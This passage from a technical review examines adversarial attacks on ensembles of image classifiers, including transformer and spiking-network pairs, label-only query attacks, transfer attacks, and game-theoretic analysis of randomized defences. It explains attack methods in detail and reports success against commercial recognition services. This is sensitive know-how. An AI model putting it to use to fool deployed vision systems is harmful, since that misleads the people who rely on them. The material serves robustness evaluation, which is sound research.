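As before, φ_m is the attention map if model m is a transformer, and all ones otherwise. Each weight α_m is now a grid with one entry for every pixel value, and it changes after every step.

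To judge the current weights, the attack measures how far the correct label y leads the best wrong label:

$$F = \max\Big(s_y - \max_{j \neq y} s_j,\; 0\Big),$$

where s_j is the probability given to label j. F is zero once a model is fooled. The attack then changes each weight in the direction that should reduce F:

$$\alpha_m^{(i+1)} = \alpha_m^{(i)} - r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} \odot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \alpha_m}, \qquad \frac{\partial x}{\partial \alpha_m} \approx c\,\varepsilon_s\, \mathrm{sech}^2\Big(c \sum_k \nabla_x L_k\Big) \odot \nabla_x L_m .$$

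The second formula is needed because the sign function has the same defect as a spiking neuron. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change the sign, so the slope is zero. Xu and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth S-shaped curve, tanh(cz), when they compute the slope. The constant c sets how steep the curve is, and r sets how fast the weights change.

In words, a member gains weight at a pixel value if following its gradient there would reduce the correct label's lead, and loses weight if it would increase that lead. The sech² factor is 1 where the members' gradients cancel out and below 0.01 where c times their sum exceeds 3. The weights therefore change most where a small adjustment could reverse the step. (The printed formula leaves the current weights out of that sum, so it is only a rough version of the chain rule.)

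Xu and colleagues do not specify how F combines several models. If it adds up each model's lead, a fooled model contributes nothing, and the weights shift towards the models that still classify the image correctly. This keeps the attack from getting stuck on one member, as equal-weight SAGA can.

It is less clear that the attack needs a separate weight for every pixel value. If the losses are close to linear, varying the balance across the image should not help, as with the attention map. The benefit more likely comes from adapting the weights to each image and step, but the experiments do not separate this effect from that of per-pixel weighting.

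### Results against undefended pairs

The study appeared in Neurocomputing in 2025, and a revised version renames the attack Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE). Xu and colleagues made two changes to the attack. At each step, it now tries several surrogates and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It also computes F from logits instead of probabilities, which avoids the tiny gradients that arise when a model is very confident.

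The table gives joint success rates for both versions, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. The spiking networks were trained from scratch unless marked as converted.

| Pair | Best attack on one member | SAGA, equal weights | Auto-SAGA | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 and spiking ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 23.9% | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| ViT-L-16 and spiking VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 52.4% | 73.2% | 97.8% |
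| Spiking ResNet and converted spiking VGG, CIFAR-10 | 15.3% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| Convolutional VGG and its converted version, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 87.2% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| ViT-L-16 and spiking ResNet, ImageNet | 66.1% | 73.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| BiT-152x4 and spiking ResNet, ImageNet | 30.8% | 89.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the first pair, transfer was below 10% in both directions, but Auto-SAGA found a change that fooled both models for more than 90% of images. The pair of spiking networks was the most robust, but Auto-SAGA still fooled both on 61.6% of images. On ImageNet, it succeeded at least 97.3% of the time against each of the seven pairs tested.

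The comparison with SAGA is unfair, though, because Xu and colleagues gave both models a weight of 0.5 instead of tuning the weights. Tuning had greatly raised SAGA's joint success against the transformer and the BiT model, and might have closed much of the gap here.

The revised version has a better comparison for one pair, a convolutional VGG and the spiking ResNet on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues tested an older ensemble attack that uses fixed weights, adds momentum and randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. With 40 steps, it fooled both models on 86.6% of images, compared with 90.4% for MDSE and 26.6% for equal-weight SAGA. Automatic weighting therefore wasn't necessary to break this pair, although it saves the attacker from searching for good weights. Equal-weight SAGA had done slightly better with 19 steps (31.9%) than with 40, which is another sign that it was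 following a poor direction.

### Pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks

The results were very different when both members were spiking networks with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues used four training methods. Two came from work on convolutional networks: DM, which adds training pictures made by a diffusion model, and FAT, which stops the training attacks early so that they do not become too strong. HIRE and TIC were designed for spiking networks. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

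| Pair | Success against each member alone | Joint success, best attack on one member | Joint success, Auto-SAGA | Joint success, MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM and TIC | 56.0%, 100% | 8.6% | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| DM and FAT | 56.0%, 73.2% | 22.0% | 24.4% | 29.7% |
| DM and HIRE | 56.0%, 98.5% | 8.5% | 21.4% | 38.5% |
| FAT and HIRE | 73.2%, 98.5% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 47.1% |
| TIC and HIRE | 100%, 98.5% | 57.8% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

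Auto-PGD fools the DM network on 56.0% of images and the TIC network on 100%, but Auto-SAGA fools both at once on only 22.2%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that combining two such networks can significantly improve robustness.

How much pairing the two networks helps depends on the rule for combining them. Under random selection, an attacker could ignore the DM network, fool the TIC network every time, and succeed on at least half the images. The pair would then be little or no better than the DM network alone, which keeps 44.0% robust accuracy. Under consensus with rejection, the low joint rate would help, unless a better attack could raise it.

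Several results suggest that one could. Against FAT and HIRE, joint success rose from 22.6% to 47.1% when the attack could choose among several surrogates instead of just one. More than half the images on which MDSE succeeded had looked safe because of a poor gradient. Equal-weight SAGA also did worse than single-member attacks against several of these pairs, including TIC and HIRE (38.6% versus 57.8%). A properly weighted joint attack should never do worse, since it could give one member a weight of zero.

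The surrogates themselves can also be improved. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, start from a trade-off. A narrow surrogate resembles the true step more closely, but it is almost zero for any neuron whose potential is not near the threshold. A wide one gives every neuron a gradient but a less accurate one. Their method sets the sharpness separately for each neuron i, time step t and image:

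$$\text{sharpness}_{i,t} = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |V_{i,t} - \vartheta|} ,$$

where the average runs over the steps of the attack so far and ω is a constant that the tester tunes. A neuron that stays within 0.1 of its threshold gets a surrogate ten times as narrow as one that stays 1.0 away. (The full method lowers the sharpness slightly when this distance varies a lot.) Wang and colleagues combine this with an attack that uses momentum and adapts its step size at each pixel value.

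On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, the form of adversarial training that DM also uses, the new attack succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for Auto-PGD using the surrogate from training. For another type of spiking neuron, success rose from 78.5% to 98.6%, so most of that network's apparent robustness came from bad gradients. The success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, whereas Xu and colleagues stopped at 40. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. They tested only single networks, but a surrogate that fails against one network will also distort that network's contribution to a blended gradient.

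However, poor surrogates cannot easily explain the result for DM and TIC. Auto-PGD fooled the TIC network at least 99.7% of the time with every surrogate tested, and giving the joint attack several surrogates raised its success by only about three percentage points. Some of this pair's robustness may be real. The DM network withstands the attack on 44% of images, so joint success cannot exceed about 56% unless someone finds a better attack on that network. Because the network withstands the attack so often, many of the changes that do fool it probably use nearly the whole budget. As in the linear example, fooling two models at once can take a larger change than fooling one. Even a small increase would put many joint examples over the budget here, but it would hardly matter for an undefended network that fails well inside the budget.

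The DM and TIC pair probably has some real joint robustness, but on fewer than the 74.6% of images on which MDSE failed. The pair also loses accuracy on unaltered pictures. The DM network labels only 66.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so under consensus with rejection the pair could answer correctly on at most that share, while ViT-L-16 alone gets 99.1% right. The success rates above do not reflect this loss, because they count only pictures that both networks get right.

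## Attackers who cannot see the gradients

SAGA and its successors need every member's weights. Mahmood and colleagues argue that an attacker without those weights has a much harder task, and they call the black-box robustness of the ViT and BiT pair the most significant result of their study. They kept the same members and random selection, and tested one query-based attack and one that uses a substitute model. The pair did far better than single models against both attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was still 98.2%.

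### A search that uses only labels

The query attack, *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), is designed for an attacker who sees only the final label. Most small changes to an image leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. RayS therefore looks for useful information at the boundary where the label changes. It picks a direction, measures how far the image must move that way to reach the boundary, and then searches for directions in which the distance is shorter.

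Each direction is a list of +1s and −1s, one for every pixel value, so a move changes all the pixel values by the same amount, some up and some down. Chen and Gu chose such directions because gradient attacks with a cap on pixel changes mostly end up at points of this kind. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with +1 everywhere and find the distance to the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval (a binary search).
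2. Flip the signs in one block of the image.
3. Query the image at the best distance so far, but in the new direction. If the label is still correct, discard the direction.
4. If the label is wrong, run a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keep the direction.
5. After trying every block, make the blocks smaller and repeat.

Step 3 saves most of the queries, because a poor direction uses only one. The attack succeeds if the final change fits within the perturbation budget. Although RayS uses so little information, Chen and Gu found that it could reduce the robust accuracy of some published defences to as much as 28 points below their robust accuracy under PGD.

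Mahmood and colleagues allowed the attacker 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for single models was 14.5% for ViT-L-16, 3.7% for BiT-101x3 and 0.8% for ResNet-56. Using the pair instead of a single model raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 points on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points on ImageNet.

### Why the gain on CIFAR-10 looks too large

If the gain was 66.5 points, the pair must have kept at least 66.5% robust accuracy, which is more than differences between the members can explain. Suppose an attack fooled the BiT model as often as RayS does when it attacks that model alone, but never fooled the transformer. Under random selection, the pair's robust accuracy would be (3.7 + 100) / 2 = 51.9%. If the attack fooled only the transformer, robust accuracy would be 57.3%. So RayS did worse against the pair than it would have done by attacking either member and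 ignoring the other, even if no adversarial examples transferred between them.

The likely reason is that RayS needs consistent answers, which random selection does not always give. An altered image that fools neither member always gets the correct label, and one that fools both always gets a wrong label. But an image that fools only one member gets a wrong label half the time, and a single misleading answer can spoil a binary search.

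In an invented example, the first member fails in some direction once the pixel values have moved by 0.025, and the second only at 0.1. The budget is 0.031, so a successful attack on the first member exists. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.16 and queries the midpoint, 0.08. Only the first member is wrong there, so the defence returns the correct label half the time. When it does, the search rules out everything below 0.08 in this direction. If the defence returns a wrong label, the search continues below 0.08, with the same 50% chance of error at 0.04 and again at 0.03. Overall, the search ends within the budget only about one time in seven, whereas against the first member alone it would always do so.

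Later directions can repair some of these errors, but the defence also makes RayS discard half the directions that would have improved its attack on one member. Even without these problems, RayS would tend towards images that fool only one member, and these succeed only half the time. RayS keeps the shortest distance at which it has seen a wrong label, and that distance usually comes from the member that is easier to fool. A direction that would fool both members at a slightly larger distance then fails the check in step 3, even if that distance is within the budget.

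This explanation is an inference, because Mahmood and colleagues did not run RayS with repeated queries, which would show how much of the gain comes from noise. The case is weaker on ImageNet. No single model they tested there kept more than about 30%, so the pair kept at most about 62%. They also did not run RayS on BiT-152x4 alone.

### Query attacks that allow for noise

The closest evidence comes from Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*. They started from HopSkipJump, another attack that uses only labels. It finds the boundary by binary search, tries many small random changes there to estimate which way the boundary faces, and takes a step. They then replaced a small share of the classifier's answers with random other labels. The table gives the median size of the change each attack needed to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, so a smaller number means a better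 attack:

| Answers replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

HopSkipJump needed a change nearly four times as large when one answer in 20 was replaced. PopSkipJump avoids this by treating the binary search as a statistical problem. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve between the original and the altered image, and it estimates the curve's centre, steepness and noise level from the answers so far. It places each new query where the answer should be most informative. The estimated noise then determines how many random changes the attack needs at the boundary. PopSkipJump did as well against several published randomised defences as HopSkipJump did against the same models without the defence.

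Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention answers drawn from different classifiers as one source of such noise. The result probably carries over to RayS and the ViT and BiT pair, but it does not directly apply, because a random choice between two members produces a stepped curve rather than an S-shaped one. The probability of a correct answer falls from 100% to 50% where the first member fails, then to zero where the second fails.

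In one respect this makes the attacker's job easier, because a wrong label always means that at least one member has failed. To check whether an image fools both, the attacker can resubmit it until a correct label appears. This takes one query if the image fools neither member and two on average if it fools one. After ten wrong labels in a row, the chance that one member is still right is about one in a thousand. Most directions in RayS fail this check, so a budget of 10,000 queries would still cover thousands of them.

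Designers of other defences have noticed the same weakness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects a classifier by altering the scores it returns, rejects a randomised version of its own method because an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appear. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) needs a separate definition of attack success for randomised models, since the same image may fail on one query and succeed on the next. Standard ray searches, including the faster one in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), still assume a fixed classifier. A randomised defence may withstand them only because it violates that assumption. For gradient attacks, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) likewise concludes that robustness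 gains under standard attacks give a false sense of security.

### Training a substitute on the defence's own labels

This kind of noise should matter much less to the second attack, the adaptive transfer attack. The attacker has the original training pictures, sends them to the defence, and trains a substitute model on the labels it returns. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting pictures to the defence. Random selection hardly affects the labels, because two accurate members rarely disagree about ordinary pictures.

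Mahmood and colleagues first tried different substitutes on single CIFAR-10 models, using a tenth of the training pictures and MIM as the white-box attack:

| Model attacked | Substitute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | 22.6% |
| BiT-101x3 | VGG-16 | 66.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | VGG-16 | 84.4% |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-32, no pretraining | 92.4% |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-32, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 53.0% |

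ViT-B-32 is a transformer with larger patches than ViT-L-16. The researchers conclude that an attacker must choose the substitute more carefully when the target is a transformer. A transformer architecture was not enough on its own. A transformer without pretraining did worse than the convolutional VGG-16, probably because it learned little from a tenth of the pictures.

The main test used the pretrained ViT-B-32 and all the training images. The pair kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. The test covered only CIFAR-10 because it required so much computation.

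Their own transfer study casts doubt on the 57%. It included a ViT-B-32 with the same pretraining, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. MIM images made on that model fooled ViT-L-16 75.5% of the time and BiT-101x3 62.0% of the time. Under random selection, the pair would therefore have kept only about 31%. The same calculation for all three datasets, using the substitute that works best against the pair, gives:

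| Dataset | Substitute | ViT fooled | BiT fooled | Pair's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B-32 | 75.5% | 62.0% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B-32 | 83.6% | 61.1% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L-16 at 224 pixels | 64.5% | 26.9% | 54.3% |

These attacks send no queries, and the attacker needs only the training pictures, a pretrained model and ordinary fine-tuning, all of which Mahmood and colleagues already granted. On CIFAR-10 the result is only about five points above the 26.0% that SAGA left with full access to both members. It is unclear why the adaptive attack did so much worse with the same architecture, though its substitute may have been less well trained. An outsider's model might also transfer a little less well than one fine-tuned by the same team as the targets, but 57% is still too high an estimate of what the pair keeps against this kind of attacker.

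The attacker could also use more than one substitute. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) points out that an attacker can query a randomised defence for labels, train several networks on them, and attack those networks together. Against an ensemble of a transformer and a BiT model, the obvious choice is one substitute of each kind.

### Attacks built to cross architectures

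MIM is a general-purpose attack. Since 2021, researchers have also developed many attacks specifically to transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. All of them are based on the idea that an attack transfers poorly when it exploits details specific to the substitute model.

Pay No Attention (2022) applies this idea to the attention layers. Such a layer multiplies a matrix of attention weights, A, by a matrix V that holds the contents of the patches. By the product rule, a small change in the image changes the output by

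$$d(AV) = A\,dV + (dA)\,V .$$

The second term describes how the change redirects the transformer's attention. Pay No Attention drops this term and computes the gradient as if the attention weights were fixed. A companion technique, PatchOut, alters only a random selection of patches at each step, so that the attack does not depend on all of them. Token gradient regularisation (2023) keeps the attention gradients but scales them down, and removes the most extreme values in each layer. Otherwise a few very large values might make the attack rely on quirks of that one transformer.

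Other attacks combine several substitutes. AdaEA (2023) adjusts each substitute's weight during the attack according to how much it contributes, and filters out parts of the gradient on which the substitutes disagree. AdaEA resembles Auto-SAGA, except that its substitutes only stand in for an unknown target.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) change the substitutes themselves in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*. They take four transformers and make three randomised versions of each. One version drops attention heads at random, another multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes features in the layers between the attention layers. To decide how much randomness to add, they test how well attack images made on each altered transformer fool the other three. They also give more weight to substitutes whose loss is still low, because with equal weights one transformer was fooled almost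 every time and two others less than 80% of the time. SAGA had the same problem with equal weights.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, the attack fooled eight mainly convolutional targets 88.3% of the time on average. This was 15.3 points more than SMER, the best earlier ensemble attack. But Cao and colleagues tripled the step size for their own attack, while the competing attacks kept the usual one. Without the larger steps and the reweighting, their attack reached 78.8%, so the randomised transformers account for about six points of the lead.

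### Gradients from the parts a model ignores

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers and convolutional networks often rely on different parts of a picture. When noise covered the areas most important to a small ResNet, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, and that of transformers by less than 10%. One kind of model may therefore use the parts that the other ignores. The paper's attack, NAMEA, follows gradients from both the parts a model uses and the parts it ignores.

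NAMEA uses two small transformers and two small convolutional networks as substitutes. "Attention" here means the areas that contribute most to the score of the correct label, which Zou and colleagues can compute for either kind of model. Each of the ten main steps has three parts:

1. Take 16 small trial steps on a copy of the image, each using the gradient of one randomly chosen substitute. Keep the last gradient, g₁.
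2. Take another 16 trial steps on a second copy, but first cover the chosen substitute's attention area with random noise each time. Keep the last gradient, g₂.
3. Add g₁ to the part of g₂ that lies outside the attention area, and move the real image by the sign of the sum.

The budget was 8/255, or about 0.031. Zou and colleagues combined each attack with a basic iterative attack and with a stronger one that adds momentum and randomly resizes the image. The table gives average success against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, none of which served as a substitute:

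| Attack | Transformers, basic | Convolutional, basic | Transformers, stronger | Convolutional, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.3% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AdaEA | 30.8% | 41.6% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| SMER | 32.6% | 38.7% | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| NAMEA | 46.7% | 51.0% | 77.5% | 83.7% |

NAMEA's lead over AdaEA is large in both settings. AdaEA's advantage over plain averaging nearly disappears on convolutional networks when the stronger attack replaces the basic one. NAMEA computes 320 trial gradients per image, against 40 for plain averaging. The extra computation does not seem to explain all of NAMEA's lead, because replacing the second set of trial steps with the same number of randomly transformed copies of the image gave lower success rates. Leaving out the second set altogether lowered the success rate by 9.2 points.

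The attack also worked on commercial image recognition services. It removed the correct label from the top five answers for 55 of 100 images on Google's service, 53 on Alibaba's and 64 on Baidu's.

SAGA gives more weight to the parts of the image that the transformer attends to. Pay No Attention does nearly the reverse by discarding the gradient through the attention weights, and NAMEA does so by adding gradients from areas outside the model's focus. The two approaches do not contradict each other, because SAGA attacks the same transformer whose attention it measures, while an attacker with only a substitute model has no reason to think that the target attends to the same places.

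### The same attacks under equal conditions

Published success rates are hard to compare because studies use different budgets, substitutes and targets. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, with a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The averages below cover its ordinary models and leave out any that served as a substitute:

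| Attack | Substitute | Convolutional networks fooled | Transformers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | ResNet-50 | 50% | 23% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 99% | 95% |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | ViT | 58% | 60% |
| Token gradient regularisation | ViT | 69% | 69% |
| LL2S | ViT | 84% | 86% |
| Plain averaging | Four convolutional networks | – | 54% |
| AdaEA | Four convolutional networks | – | 54% |
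| MBA | Four convolutional networks | – | 71% |

Attacks designed for transformers have improved steadily, and LL2S, which randomly thins out and reorders parts of the substitute, performs much better than Pay No Attention. But the best result comes from OPS, which combines gradients from many randomly transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the image. It computes them all on a single ResNet-50 and doesn't use attention.

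AdaEA did no better than plain averaging here. Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that ensemble attacks with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform simple averaging. Three of the four attacks they cite had a lower overall average than plain averaging, and the fourth, AdaEA, was ahead by 0.3 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdaEA, whose designers meant it for mixtures of transformers and convolutional networks. MBA did better by sampling many variants of its substitutes.

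The conditions were not fully equal, because attacks that combine many gradients at each step use much more computation. Wang and colleagues ask future studies to report how much computation each attack uses. The benchmark's comparison of ensemble attacks also leaves out NAMEA and ViT-EnsembleAttack.

### What these attacks would do to a mixed pair

None of these tests used an ensemble of a transformer and a convolutional network as the target. The results for single models still put limits on how well such a pair could do, because each attack made one set of images and tried it on every target. As with SAGA, the members' separate rates give the average success rate and limits on the joint rate:

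| Attack | Pair | Budget | Members fooled | Average success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAMEA, basic | ViT-B and BiT-50x1 | 0.031 | 43.0%, 52.1% | 47.6% | 0–43.0% |
| NAMEA, stronger | ViT-B and BiT-50x1 | 0.031 | 72.7%, 86.0% | 79.4% | 58.7–72.7% |
| OPS | ViT and VGG-16 | 0.063 | 90.6%, 98.8% | 94.7% | 89.4–90.6% |

Ordinary mistakes may account for a few percentage points of these rates. Even so, under random selection the first pair would keep only about 21% robust accuracy against the stronger version of NAMEA, at half the budget that Mahmood and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. The second pair would keep about 5% against an attacker who has only a ResNet-50. The 2021 pair might do better because its models are larger and its transformer takes larger images. But low transfer under MIM is no longer a good reason to expect a mixed pair to resist black-box attackers.

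Consensus with rejection would protect such a pair better than random selection, because both members must return the same wrong label. The benchmark's targeted tests give some idea of how hard this is to achieve. With 300 steps on a ResNet-50, the L2T attack, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, made VGG-16 return a chosen wrong label 80.5% of the time and the ViT 41.5% of the time. Both members would therefore return the chosen label for between 22.0% and 41.5% of the images. That is far below the 89% or more that OPS achieves when any wrong label counts, but still a substantial failure rate for a defence whose weights the attacker has never seen.

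## Choosing a model at random, and the best mixture to choose from

So far, random selection has meant that each model in a pair answers half the time. The defender can choose other odds, and the best odds depend on the attack. The attacker may know the odds but cannot predict the draw. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender picks a probability for each model, the attacker picks an attack, and the payoff is the robust accuracy.

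### A game with two models and three attacks

The tables that Mahmood and colleagues published in 2021 contain the payoffs for one such game, between ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3 on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the robust accuracy of the model that happens to answer:

| Attack | ViT answers | BiT answers |
|---|---|---|
| MIM on the ViT | 5.9% | 55.3% |
| MIM on the BiT model | 88.0% | 0% |
| SAGA | 27.3% | 24.7% |

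A defender who always used the ViT would keep 5.9% robust accuracy, and one who always used the BiT model would keep none. Suppose that the attacker has only the two MIM attacks and that the defender uses the ViT with probability p. The expected robust accuracy, in per cent, is

$$5.9p + 55.3(1-p) \;\text{ if the attacker targets the ViT,} \qquad 88.0\,p \;\text{ if the attacker targets the BiT model.}$$

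As p increases, the first expression falls and the second rises, so the defender's worst case is best where they are equal. This happens at p = 0.40, where both are 35.4%. The attacker can also limit the defender to 35.4% by targeting the ViT 64% of the time and the BiT model 36% of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Choosing at random between two almost defenceless models therefore seems to give a defence that holds on more than a third of images.

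SAGA, which follows a blend of both models' gradients, removes much of this gain. Robust accuracy under SAGA is 24.7 + 2.6p per cent, where p is the probability of choosing the ViT, so the mixture that had 35.4% now has only 25.7%. The defender does best by using the ViT about 59% of the time, which raises robust accuracy to 26.2%. The attacker's best strategy is then to use SAGA 95% of the time and MIM on the ViT otherwise. The choice of p now makes little difference, since robust accuracy stays between 25.5% and 26.2% for any p between 0.29 and 0.59.

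These figures are approximate because they come from separate runs, with 20 steps for the direct MIM attacks and ten for the transferred ones. Stronger attacks on single models would lower the figures. Auto-PGD reduces either model's accuracy to 0%, and if its images transferred as well as MIM's, the defender's accuracy would be 34.0% without SAGA and 26.1% with it.

### Why a fixed classifier can always be improved on

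*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument for randomising. It models attack and defence as a game with two categories of image, in which the defender may choose any classifier with a continuous score. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for the size of the alterations. Without a penalty, the attacker could push every image towards the boundary between the categories, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender might have no useful response.

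With the penalty, the attacker alters only images close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to change the labels in the region where those altered images end up. This creates a new boundary, so the attacker's best attack changes too. Pinot and colleagues prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other, so this cycle never ends.

A second theorem is needed to show that randomising helps. For any classifier h₁, let h₂ be the best reply to the best attack on h₁. With suitable probabilities, a mixture that uses h₁ most of the time and h₂ otherwise has a lower worst-case risk than h₁ alone. In the paper's small example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training does, prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, which leaves seven. Mixing the old and new classifiers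 equally makes six of the old attacks succeed only half the time and adds three new ones that also succeed half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

The theorem does not quantify the improvement, and it requires a perfect best reply, which real training can only approximate. Pinot and colleagues tried to do so with Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. Their mixture used the first network with 80% probability and the second with 20%. To attack the mixture, they ran 100 steps of PGD on its expected loss. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%.

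The CIFAR-10 figure must overstate the mixture's robustness, because the attack on the whole mixture was less effective than an attack on one member would have been. An attacker could target only the first network, which would presumably keep about 42% accuracy, like the single network. Even if the second network then labelled every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%, which is below the reported figure.

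### How averaging the losses misleads the attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* explains this failure. The average loss measures how confident the members are, but the attacker's success depends on how many of them give a wrong label. An attack that raises the average loss can make every member less confident without fooling any of them.

Two linear classifiers with perpendicular gradients and equal margins m show how this happens. Let the attacker change the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.2m. Moving the whole distance along one gradient fools one classifier, so choosing between the two with equal odds gives a wrong label half the time. An attack that starts from the original image and follows the gradient of the average loss moves equally along both gradients. It lowers each margin by only 1.2m/√2, or about 0.85m, so both classifiers remain correct. The measured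 robust accuracy is 100%, although the true figure is 50%.

The attack in effect targets an average classifier that is not in the ensemble. If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can also cancel out and leave the attack with no direction to follow. Training methods that make the members' gradients point in different directions can therefore make a random ensemble look more robust than it is. A more thorough search does not necessarily help. In one test, ten random restarts found images with a higher average loss than a single random start did, but the measured robust accuracy rose slightly, from 62.80% to 62.95%.

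The paper's own attack, ARC (short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), counts errors directly. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Start with the member that the defence uses most often.
2. Approximate this member by a linear classifier near the current image, and find the closest boundary at which its label changes.
3. Combine a move towards that boundary with the step planned so far. If the boundary is within reach, give the new move enough weight to cross it.
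4. Keep the combined step only if the expected accuracy of the ensemble does not rise.
5. Repeat for the remaining members, then move the image, again only if the expected accuracy does not rise.

In the linear example, ARC first moves the full 1.2m along one gradient and fools one classifier. It would then reject any combined step that fools neither classifier. For linear classifiers with two categories, the paper proves that ARC always finds a change that fools at least one member, if such a change exists and all members classify the original image correctly. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

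The tests repeated BAT with pairs of networks, using the adversarially trained one about 90% of the time. The budget was 0.031, or 0.016 on ImageNet, and SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
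| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On all four datasets, the apparent gain turned into a loss. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the 41.1% (90% of 45.7%) expected if the second network had no robustness. When the researchers varied the odds of choosing each network and measured robustness with ARC, using only the first network was always best.

A mixture of three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains each member to resist attacks that exploit the others' weaknesses, did even worse. Each network correctly labelled about 87% of images made to fool another member but had no robustness to attacks aimed directly at it. When each network was equally likely to be chosen, the mixture had 43.4% robust accuracy against PGD on the average loss and 14.9% against ARC.

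### When randomising really helps

A stronger attack can show that one mixture is weak, but not how robust the best possible mixture would be. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) work out that limit in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, assuming an attacker who knows the probability of choosing each model and finds the most damaging change within the budget for every image.

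For two members, let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of images on which the attacker can fool each of them. Let s be the share of "split" images, where the attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. On a split image, the attacker targets whichever member is more likely to answer, so equal odds are best for the defender. Elsewhere, the defender does best to favour the more robust member. Moving the odds away from one half in its favour costs an amount proportional to s and saves an amount proportional to |e₁ − e₂|. Both effects are linear, so the defender should either stay at one half or go all the way:

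$$\text{lowest attack success} = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,(e_1 + e_2 - s) & \text{if } s > |e_1 - e_2| \quad \text{(equal odds)} \\ \min(e_1, e_2) & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(the better member alone).} \end{cases}$$

Odds of 90 to 10 can therefore never be the only best choice. The 59% in the game between the ViT and the BiT model does not contradict this, because the attacker in that game, unlike a white-box attacker, had to choose an attack without regard to the particular image.

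For that pair, Auto-PGD can fool either model on every image tested, so e₁ = e₂ = 1 and the robust accuracy is s/2. It could not exceed 50% even if no change fooled both models. SAGA fools both on between 48.0% and 72.7% of images. An attacker can run SAGA first, check the result on copies of the models, and use Auto-PGD on one model wherever SAGA did not fool both. The defender's robust accuracy is then between 13.7% and 26.0%, compared with 26.2% in the simpler game.

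The formula also confirms that the published 55% for BAT on CIFAR-10 was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that an attacker can always fool BAT's second network, so e₂ = 1. If the first network has less than 50% robust accuracy by itself, as this one presumably did, the pair cannot exceed 50%, whatever the odds of choosing each network. In the ARC tests on CIFAR-10, the first network had 45.7% robust accuracy, so randomising could have added at most 4.3 points.

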